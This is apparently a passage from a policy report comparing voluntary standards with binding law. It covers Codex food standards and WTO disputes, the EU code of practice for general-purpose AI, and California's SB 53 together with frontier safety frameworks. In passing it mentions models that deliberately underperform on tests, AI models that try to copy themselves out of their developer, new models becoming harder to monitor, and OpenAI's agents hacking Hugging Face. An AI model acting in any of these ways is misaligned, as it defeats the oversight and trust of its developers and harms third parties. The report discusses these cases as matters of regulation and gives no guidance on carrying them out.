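California's growers can go beyond the federal minimum because they do it by private agreement. The state can't do the same by law for meat. The federal meat inspection statute prohibits states from adding to or changing the requirements for federally inspected plants, so those requirements are both a minimum and a maximum for state legislators. In 2012 the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down, as applied to these plants, a California law banning the slaughter of pigs too weak to walk. Federal rules allowed inspectors to examine those pigs and pass them as fit to eat.

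World trade law sets a softer upper limit for countries. Until 1995 governments could ignore a Codex standard, and many did. That year the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on food safety, animal and plant health measures took effect. It directs members to base their measures on international standards, and names Codex as the source of food safety standards. A measure that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the agreement. In effect, this gives governments a safe harbour much like the one EU harmonised standards give firms.

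A country that wants more protection than Codex standards provide must have a scientific justification, normally a risk assessment that supports its measure. If the evidence is insufficient, it can act provisionally, but it must seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The agreement does not require countries with weaker rules to raise them to the Codex level, so Codex standards remain voluntary for them and have legal consequences mainly for countries that want stricter rules.

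### The dispute over beef hormones

The European Community, now the EU, banned growth hormones in cattle in the 1980s, and from 1989 it refused to import beef from treated animals. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used six of these hormones, challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996.

In 1997 a panel ruled against the EU, partly because Codex had limits for five of the six hormones and the ban did not conform to them. The WTO's Appellate Body corrected this reasoning in January 1998. It held that a measure can be based on a standard without copying it, that members have a right to choose a higher level of protection, and that the country bringing the complaint must make the initial case.

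The EU still lost, because its studies showed that these hormones could cause cancer in general but did not assess the risk from residues in meat. The Appellate Body required an assessment of the particular risk that the ban was meant to prevent. It did not require proof that the meat was dangerous, and it allowed governments to rely on respected scientists who held a minority view.

The EU kept the ban. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to impose trade sanctions worth $116.8 million a year and Canada to impose sanctions worth C$11.3 million a year. The United States put duties of 100% on products such as Roquefort cheese. The EU commissioned more research, and in 2003 it made its ban on one hormone permanent and declared its bans on the other five provisional. In 2008 the Appellate Body overturned a finding against these new measures but did not decide whether they were lawful.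 The following year the EU agreed to let in more hormone-free beef without duty, and the United States began to withdraw its sanctions.

The EU's ban on hormones survived, so world trade law did not set an absolute limit on how strict food rules could be. It penalized being stricter than Codex without an adequate risk assessment, and the EU could bear the penalty. A small country that depends on exports to the United States might well give in before anyone brought a case, and such concessions would be hard to count because no ruling would record them.

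### Close votes at Codex

The Codex limits that the panel used against the EU had passed narrowly. The Codex Commission usually works by consensus, but it can decide by a simple majority of votes cast. It refused to adopt limits for growth hormones in 1991. In July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect, it adopted them in a secret ballot by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

Governments now had much more at stake in these votes. Exporting countries could use a Codex limit in a trade dispute, and countries with a ban could no longer ignore a vote they had lost. The panel in the hormones case held that it did not matter whether Codex had adopted a standard by consensus or by a narrow majority, so the European side's objections had no formal effect once it had lost the vote.

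The same conflict arose again over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. After several years of deadlock, the Commission adopted limits in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one supporting country had voted against the limits, the vote would have tied and they would have failed. The winning side had 50.7% of the votes, too few to pass a standard under CEN's rules or to meet the Rotterdam Convention's stricter requirement.

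FAO (2012) lists the limits as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. The experts who advise Codex had set an acceptable daily intake of one microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person. That person would reach this amount by eating 6 kilograms of meat a day at the muscle limit, or about 670 grams of kidney at the kidney limit. The limits look cautious on these figures, but the dispute was about the acceptable intake itself, since the main human study had only six volunteers, all healthy men, and one withdrew because of effects on his heart. The EU's food safety authority concluded in 2009 that this was too little evidence to set a safe intake.

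Commercial interests also influenced both sides. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* describes the vote as a victory for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada, and notes that it made foreign bans easier to challenge. In USDA's *Statement from Agriculture Secretary Vilsack* (2012), the American agriculture secretary called the vote an affirmation of the role of science. Countries with bans had meat producers to protect, and consumers who disliked the drug whatever the risk assessment found. Under the WTO agreement, consumers' dislike is not enough to justify a food safety measure, so governments defending that preference had a reason to present it as a scientific objection.

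Within days of the Codex vote, the European Commission said the EU would keep banning ractopamine, including in imports, as eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) reports. EU agriculture ministers later deplored the vote, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012). But in Taiwan, which depends heavily on American support, the legislature voted later that July to allow ractopamine in beef, and the government set the limit at 10 micrograms per kilogram, the same as the Codex limit for muscle. American officials had pressed Taiwan on the issue for years, so it might have lifted the ban without the Codex vote, but its government could now cite an international standard.

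## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the standard that has not arrived

Developers of general-purpose AI models have a voluntary code to cite for their duties under the EU's AI Act, but no equivalent of a Codex standard. The Act treats the code as temporary, and the European Commission has not yet asked anyone to write the standard that would replace it.

### A code that lasts until a standard exists

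The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Both articles let developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

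The EU AI Act needed a stopgap because its duties for general-purpose AI began a year after it entered into force, while European standards often take up to three years (Farrell and Emborg, 2025). Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025 and let the Commission write common rules itself if there was no adequate code by 2 August. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore couldn't count on avoiding detailed rules by letting the talks fail. The final text came out on 10 July.

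The code offers less legal protection than a standard would. According to its stated objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, though the practical effect of this was unclear. Legislators removed this power in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, reasoning that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. This removed one way the code could have become more binding without going through a standards body.

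It is also unclear whether developers could still rely on the code for their other duties if the first standard covered only some, such as cybersecurity. The standard would create a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covered, but Articles 53 and 55, read literally, might end developers' right to rely on the code for the rest too. However, a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya refers to a standard that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has found suitable to cover "the relevant obligations". That suggests the code would remain usable for the other duties.

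### What the safety chapter requires

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models have systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting.

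A developer starts by writing a safety and security framework, much like the frontier safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework includes a forecast of when the company expects to have a model that reaches a higher level of risk. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, note that the code adds detail to those earlier documents, such as risk thresholds set in advance. (Prović works at the AI Office.)

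The next task is to identify the risks. Every developer must assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and write scenarios for how each risk it identifies could cause harm.

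The developer then gathers evidence on each risk. Its tests must bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skills and tools a realistic attacker would have. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

For each of the four listed risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. In an invented example for biological weapons, a tier 1 model saves a trained biologist some time, and a tier 2 model enables at least 5% of novices to make a known pathogen. The developer must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. If it estimates from the tests that 4% of novices would succeed and the margin is two percentage points, it must treat the model as tier 2.

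The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But the developer chooses the tiers, the margin and the level of risk it will accept. It must justify these choices to the AI Office, but the code sets no limit that would rule out 5%.

The chapter is flexible about safeguards against misuse and much more specific about security. To prevent misuse, the developer chooses whatever is appropriate from options such as filtering the training data, monitoring user requests and releasing the model to vetted users first. To prevent theft, the developer must encrypt the model's parameters, limit who can access them and check the backgrounds of staff with access, or use other measures that achieve the same aims. A developer is exempt from the security commitment if anyone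 can already download a more capable model.

By the time it releases a model, a developer must send the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

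Finally, the developer must decide who is responsible for risk. It can, for example, have a board committee oversee risk, executives manage it in their own areas, a risk officer with no responsibility for research or products monitor it, and an audit function check the results. The public sees much less of all this than the AI Office does, because developers have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

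### What changed between the drafts and the final text

The drafters published versions in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final text. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) warned that new material might not last and that the drafters might not have reached the unchanged parts yet, so a clause that later disappeared was not necessarily a concession to anyone.

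| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks every developer must assess | Six types in November 2024, four by March 2025 | The same four, plus a required search for others |
| Decision to proceed | Risk criteria "inform" it (March) | Proceed only if risks are acceptable |
| External evaluation | Separate commitment covering risk assessments (March) | Appendix covering tests of the model |
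| Security | Goal taken from a report by RAND, a research organisation (March) | Goal based on a description of the attacker |
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Separate commitment (March) | Example of a healthy risk culture |
| Performance indicators | Dropped in March | None |

The drafters reduced the number of safety commitments from 16 in March to 10 in July, mostly by merging them. For example, the final text combines the March draft's separate commitments on documentation and on publishing information.

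The shorter list of compulsory risks changes what developers must assess. The list in the November draft included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. In the final text, discrimination is one of the examples a developer must consider when it looks for further risks, and automated research is a capability that may create them. A developer can therefore conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it must still assess the risk of cyberattacks.

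The security clause became clearer without obviously becoming weaker. Developers must protect their models against attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the attack. RAND had used almost the same description for the attackers its third security level was meant to stop. The code also covers malicious insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. It does not set a minimum level of protection against the best-resourced government hackers.

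The commitment to external evaluation became somewhat narrower. The March version covered outside assessments of the risks, which could include a company's reasoning about them. The final text requires outside evaluators to test the model, with two exemptions, one of which is for a model that is as safe as an existing one. To qualify, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the existing one on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, so a model that clearly advances the state of the art can't qualify. But the existing model may be one released before July 2025, which never had to go through the code's assessment.

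The other exemption applies if a developer looks for qualified evaluators early and still can't appoint any. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts and found that between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that independent audits before release would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. The exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it will be harder to justify as more enter the field.

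Whistleblowers lost the most in the final text, which Soder and Prović write refers only to the existing EU directive on whistleblowers. That directive probably doesn't protect employees in the United States. The code also lists not retaliating as a sign of a healthy risk culture, so their account slightly understates what remains, but a company can keep its commitment without showing every sign on the list. The drafters described whistleblower protection as a gap in the law and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

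### Lobbying and the drafters' explanations

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in April 2025 that large AI companies had privileged access to the drafters. Farrell and Emborg confirm that developers had dedicated workshops in each round, because the organisers saw them as the main addressees of the code. Civil society organisations had a separate workshop. Nearly a thousand people attended the opening meeting, and all of them could send written comments.

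The drafters gave other reasons for the changes. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says they wanted to simplify and clarify the text and had replaced performance indicators with sharper reporting commitments. In July they acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The legal explanation is plausible for the changes on whistleblowers, whom a separate EU directive already covers, but it doesn't explain why the drafters narrowed external evaluation.

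Both explanations are probably partly right. If companies had controlled the text, it would be unlikely to forbid them from releasing a model whose risks they find unacceptable. But several of the clauses that shrank would have helped outsiders check a company's work. Platforms similarly dropped many promises to give outsiders money or information when they cut back their commitments under the disinformation code.

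### Who signed

Farrell and Emborg listed 25 signatories as of mid-August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Chinese developers did not sign either.

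The number of signatures means little for safety, because many of the 25 signatories are small companies that don't build models with systemic risk. Around 11 companies worldwide had a model above the systemic-risk threshold at the time, and most developers of the most advanced models had signed.

Refusing to sign the code has less effect than it did with the disinformation code, because the AI Act has specific duties that apply whether or not a company signs. Meta still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it must show in other ways that it has done so, and it can expect more requests for information. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

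The chapter's coverage also depends on the threshold. The drafters assumed the chapter would apply to between five and 15 companies. By July 2025, according to Soder and Prović, about 33 models were above the threshold, and the drafters cited estimates that there would be hundreds within a few years. They asked the Commission to adjust the threshold or find a better test. If the Commission doesn't, many more companies will have to follow rules meant for a handful and will have good reason to lobby for weaker ones.

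### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the duties for the first year. That period ended on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand information, test models, order their withdrawal and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

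The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August. In November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after safety incidents at both companies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, warned that incidents such as the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents were likely to recur.

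Signatories should already have reported any serious incidents, including the causes and how they responded. The Commission may be asking questions because those reports were incomplete, or it may just be checking them. Either way, officials can compare the answers with the code's specific requirements.

### Whether to ask for a standard now

According to the European Parliament, the Commission had still not requested a standard for general-purpose AI models as of October 2026. It described the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, though the code has weaker legal effect. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the code first.

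The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows which of the code's methods work. Soder and Prović point out that framework documents, model reports and incident records could provide the first detailed evidence of how leading companies manage risk. A standard written in 2025 would have relied mostly on the companies' own policies and the drafters' judgement.

Speed is another argument for a code over a standard. The code took less than a year to write, whereas the first AI standard for high-risk systems took almost three and a half years from request to citation. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long, the standard would arrive in mid-2030. By then the test methods in the request could be badly out of date. The drafters proposed reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. However,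 the March draft noted that companies would still have to sign each update, so each one would give them a chance to leave.

A standard could also be weaker than the code. Experts with no financial interest in AI companies wrote the code, but company employees sit on the committees that write European standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry's role in setting standards and the discretion the rules leave to developers could weaken the limits on AI systems that act on their own.

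The main problem with waiting for the standard is legal uncertainty. A signatory that follows every measure in the code can't be sure that the Commission will find it compliant, and a company that refuses to sign has no official alternative to follow. As with the late standards for high-risk systems, this uncertainty matters most for smaller companies.

Critics also object that companies largely assess themselves. In an open letter described by Uuk, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about test results and computing power.

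That is a good reason to strengthen enforcement, but not necessarily to write a standard. A company could also declare for itself that it followed a standard, and the presumption of conformity would make that claim harder to challenge. Officials need staff who can repeat the tests. In July 2025 the code's drafters endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

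Waiting seems justified for now, provided the Commission uses the time to check what companies are doing. The case for waiting will weaken if several rounds of reports pass without a public account of which measures worked.

### More precision without a standard

Meanwhile, the code is becoming more detailed. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, an official report on how to interpret the commitment on responsibility for risk. The report analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a list of priorities and a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibilities.

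The Commission has also set up a taskforce in which signatories and officials discuss how to apply the code. Together, the taskforce and the report can settle what a word like "appropriate" means in practice. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, they make the code more precise but not more binding.

More precision helps companies comply and gives officials clearer grounds for criticism. But a checklist can lead companies to do no more than it requires, as critics feared the safe harbour in Britain's Online Safety Act would. The taskforce consists of the companies that have to follow the code, so its interpretations may suit them better than those of the much larger group that commented on the drafts.

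### What a future standard should keep

Anyone comparing a future standard with the code should look for these clauses:

| Subject | What the code requires | Wording that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to proceed | Go ahead only if risks are acceptable | Assessment "informs" the decision |
| Listed risks | Always assess all four | Developer selects the relevant risks |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, one not yet reached, with a safety margin | Tiers without a margin |
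| External evaluation | Required, with two exemptions | Recommended "where appropriate" |
| Evaluators' working conditions | Adequate time (20 business days is usually enough) and access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | Access only to the public version |
| Evaluators' findings after release | No retaliation, and normally no more than 30 business days' delay before publication | Company must approve publication |
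| Security | Protection against a defined attacker | Developer chooses the attacker |
| Model reports | Sent to the AI Office around release and kept up to date | Available on request |
| Serious incidents | First report within two to 15 days | Report "without undue delay" |
| Responsibility for risk | Defined roles with adequate resources | General statement of responsibility |

The Code's clauses on external evaluation and responsibility for risk seem most likely to be left out of a standard. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, but it doesn't say that outsiders must do it, and it doesn't mention risk officers or board committees. The Commission's reviewers also prefer requirements for products to requirements for companies. If a standard covered the rest of Article 55 without these clauses, a developer could gain the presumption of conformity without appointing a risk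 officer or letting an outsider test its model before release.

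## When the law makes AI companies keep their own promises

The EU's code sets the same requirements for every developer that signs it, but American states have let each developer write its own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them if they don't follow it. The companies decide most of what goes in their frameworks, and many had already promised governments that they would publish one.

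### Two rounds of pledges

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments ranged from testing models for dangers to researching problems such as climate change. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

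The Seoul commitments of May 2024 dealt more specifically with severe risks. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that 16 companies signed at the summit, and the total later reached 20. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

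Neither pledge set a penalty, and nobody checked the White House commitments systematically until a group of American researchers did so in 2025.

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreeing on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

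The average company met 53% of the indicators, or 16 of 30. OpenAI did best with 25 and Apple did worst with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its other results. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators and the other five met at most two each, so the average can't be more than 21%.

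Some of these zeros may reflect secrecy, since a company that doesn't disclose its programme for catching insider threats scores the same as a company without one. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. Several signatories also barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

Other scores are probably too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they didn't generate any. All 16 got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for giving the government non-public information.

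The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

They recommend that future commitments be more precise, suit each type of company and let the public verify compliance. SB 53 does more about verification than about the other two.

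### What California made binding

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, lists the other main duties. A company must publish a report on its risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model. It must also give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, and it can't punish employees who report violations or serious dangers. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

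| White House commitment | Corresponding duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, with outside help | Describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors |
| Share information about risks | Report serious incidents and internal risk assessments to the state |
| Protect model weights | Describe security practices |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | None |
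| Label AI-generated sound and images | None (a separate California law covers it) |
| Publish abilities, limits and test results | Publish a report with each new model |
| Research risks to society, such as bias | None |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | None |

California therefore took up only the four commitments closest to catastrophic risk, much as British ministers chose three of 13 guidelines for connected devices. The law also leaves out companies that signed the White House commitments but mostly build on other companies' models, while its size and revenue thresholds bring in xAI, which never signed.

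The law strictly requires a company to follow its own framework, but the framework can be lax, and the state has little power to question whether it is good enough. Suppose company A promises to withhold any model that would enable at least 5% of novices to make a dangerous pathogen, and company B sets its limit at 50%. If both release a model that would enable 6%, only company A has broken the law.

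The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's similar law to American securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their risks and lets investors judge them. The comparison is imperfect because the people who would suffer from a pandemic or a large cyberattack cannot opt out of the risk, as investors can by not buying a share.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is only 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU's AI Act would allow a fine of $600 million for the same company. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably matter more to a large developer than California's fine.

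Most leading companies could comply without changing much. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices it and many other developers already followed. Near-perfect compliance would therefore be weak evidence of the law's effect, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties. The law may do more to stop companies from abandoning these practices later than to change what they do now.

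### The stronger bills

California's legislature had passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*, it would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, requiring developers to test them for specific dangers and prohibiting the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The official digest, reproduced by LegiPlex, shows that the bill would also have required a yearly independent audit from 2026 and let the attorney general see the full results.

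Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in his veto message to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new bill as narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch".

New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two laws now have largely the same scope, with some differences that matter to developers. For example, New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets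 up an office to oversee them.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after industry heavily influenced the negotiations. Illinois kept one in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
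| Start | None | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires such an audit. The auditor will check whether a company has followed its own framework. In the example above, an auditor could catch company A's broken promise but would have to pass company B. Illinois's audits should make compliance more credible without making any framework stricter.

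According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks. The modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the stronger ones failed. This fits the worry that voluntary practice determines how strict later laws are. But SB 1047 reached the governor's desk when several companies already had frameworks, so the frameworks didn't stop legislators from asking for more.

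### Whether a binding framework discourages promises

A company that is legally required to follow its own safety framework has a reason to promise less in it. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. According to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), the company had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed tests. If SB 53 had applied and the company's framework had contained that deadline, the delay would have been a violation, so a cautious lawyer would replace a specific commitment such as "every three months" with a vaguer one such as "regularly".

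SB 53 also makes it harder for companies to back out of their commitments. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can still weaken the framework, but journalists and legislators will find out.

Anthropic avoided much of this conflict by keeping two documents. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. The company put its legal commitments into a new Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

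Other companies may do something similar. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a "Frontier Governance Framework" that a developer designed to match all three state laws. Having two documents lets a company keep ambitious goals in one without risking a fine for missing them. But the state can then enforce only the other, which the company wrote with fines in mind.

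### Anthropic's policy before and after the law

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The next table compares the last version before the law with the versions since, up to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | May 2025 | February to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep risks acceptable | Delay the most capable models only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or to match rivals that all have strong safeguards |
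| Existing safeguards against misuse and theft | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Future safeguards | Set for two levels beyond current models | Set for the next level only |
| Security against government hackers | Required at higher capability levels | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | Single threshold, at replacing all research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress |
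| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Added |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Reports on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Overall assessment every three to six months, including some models used only internally |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No commitment | Significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable |

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic weakened its promises about future models, which will probably be more dangerous, but did not lower any existing safeguard.

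Anthropic's new conditions for a delay are narrow. If it has no clear lead, it promises to delay a highly capable model only when all rivals with such models can make strong arguments that theirs are safe. If there were five such rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting that condition, all five would meet it only about 33% of the time. As in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, one careless developer can release the others from their commitments. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it doesn't promise one.

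Later updates in 2026 both strengthened and weakened the company's commitments. In April the company allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors, to request external reviews of the risk reports. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see completely unredacted reports, and now requires only that at least 200 employees see them.

SB 53 seems to have preserved coverage of some risks that Anthropic's voluntary policy dropped. The compliance framework that Anthropic published in December covers radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks. The February rewrite of the voluntary policy removed the radiological and nuclear categories and the references to cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this. The legal document was therefore broader than the voluntary one on these subjects, the opposite of what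 one would expect if fear of liability alone had decided what each document covered.

### Competition, evidence or the law

In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not determine conclusively whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone.

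Biological weapons illustrate how hard it is to test a model's risks. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that its models had reached them, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

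The company argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The argument is serious, but any company in a race can make it. It also assumes that a company would do more good by staying at the frontier than by pausing, which is a convenient assumption for that company.

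The timing suggests that SB 53 didn't cause the retreat. In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. SB 53's sponsor didn't propose its transparency requirements until July 2025. Anthropic had also been loosening details of its policy since October 2024, when it replaced some precise testing rules with general ones.

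OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also made their frameworks more conditional before the law passed. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but promised to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a category that needed formal thresholds and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some models used only internally.

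These revisions contain additions as well as cuts, and competition explains the cuts better than the law does. The law may have made Anthropic's decision easier, since the company could rewrite its voluntary policy without changing the document California enforces. By contrast, LinkedIn cited auditing problems when it dropped promises under the EU disinformation code.

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Two months later, it openly dropped its commitment to pause, in a document the law didn't cover.

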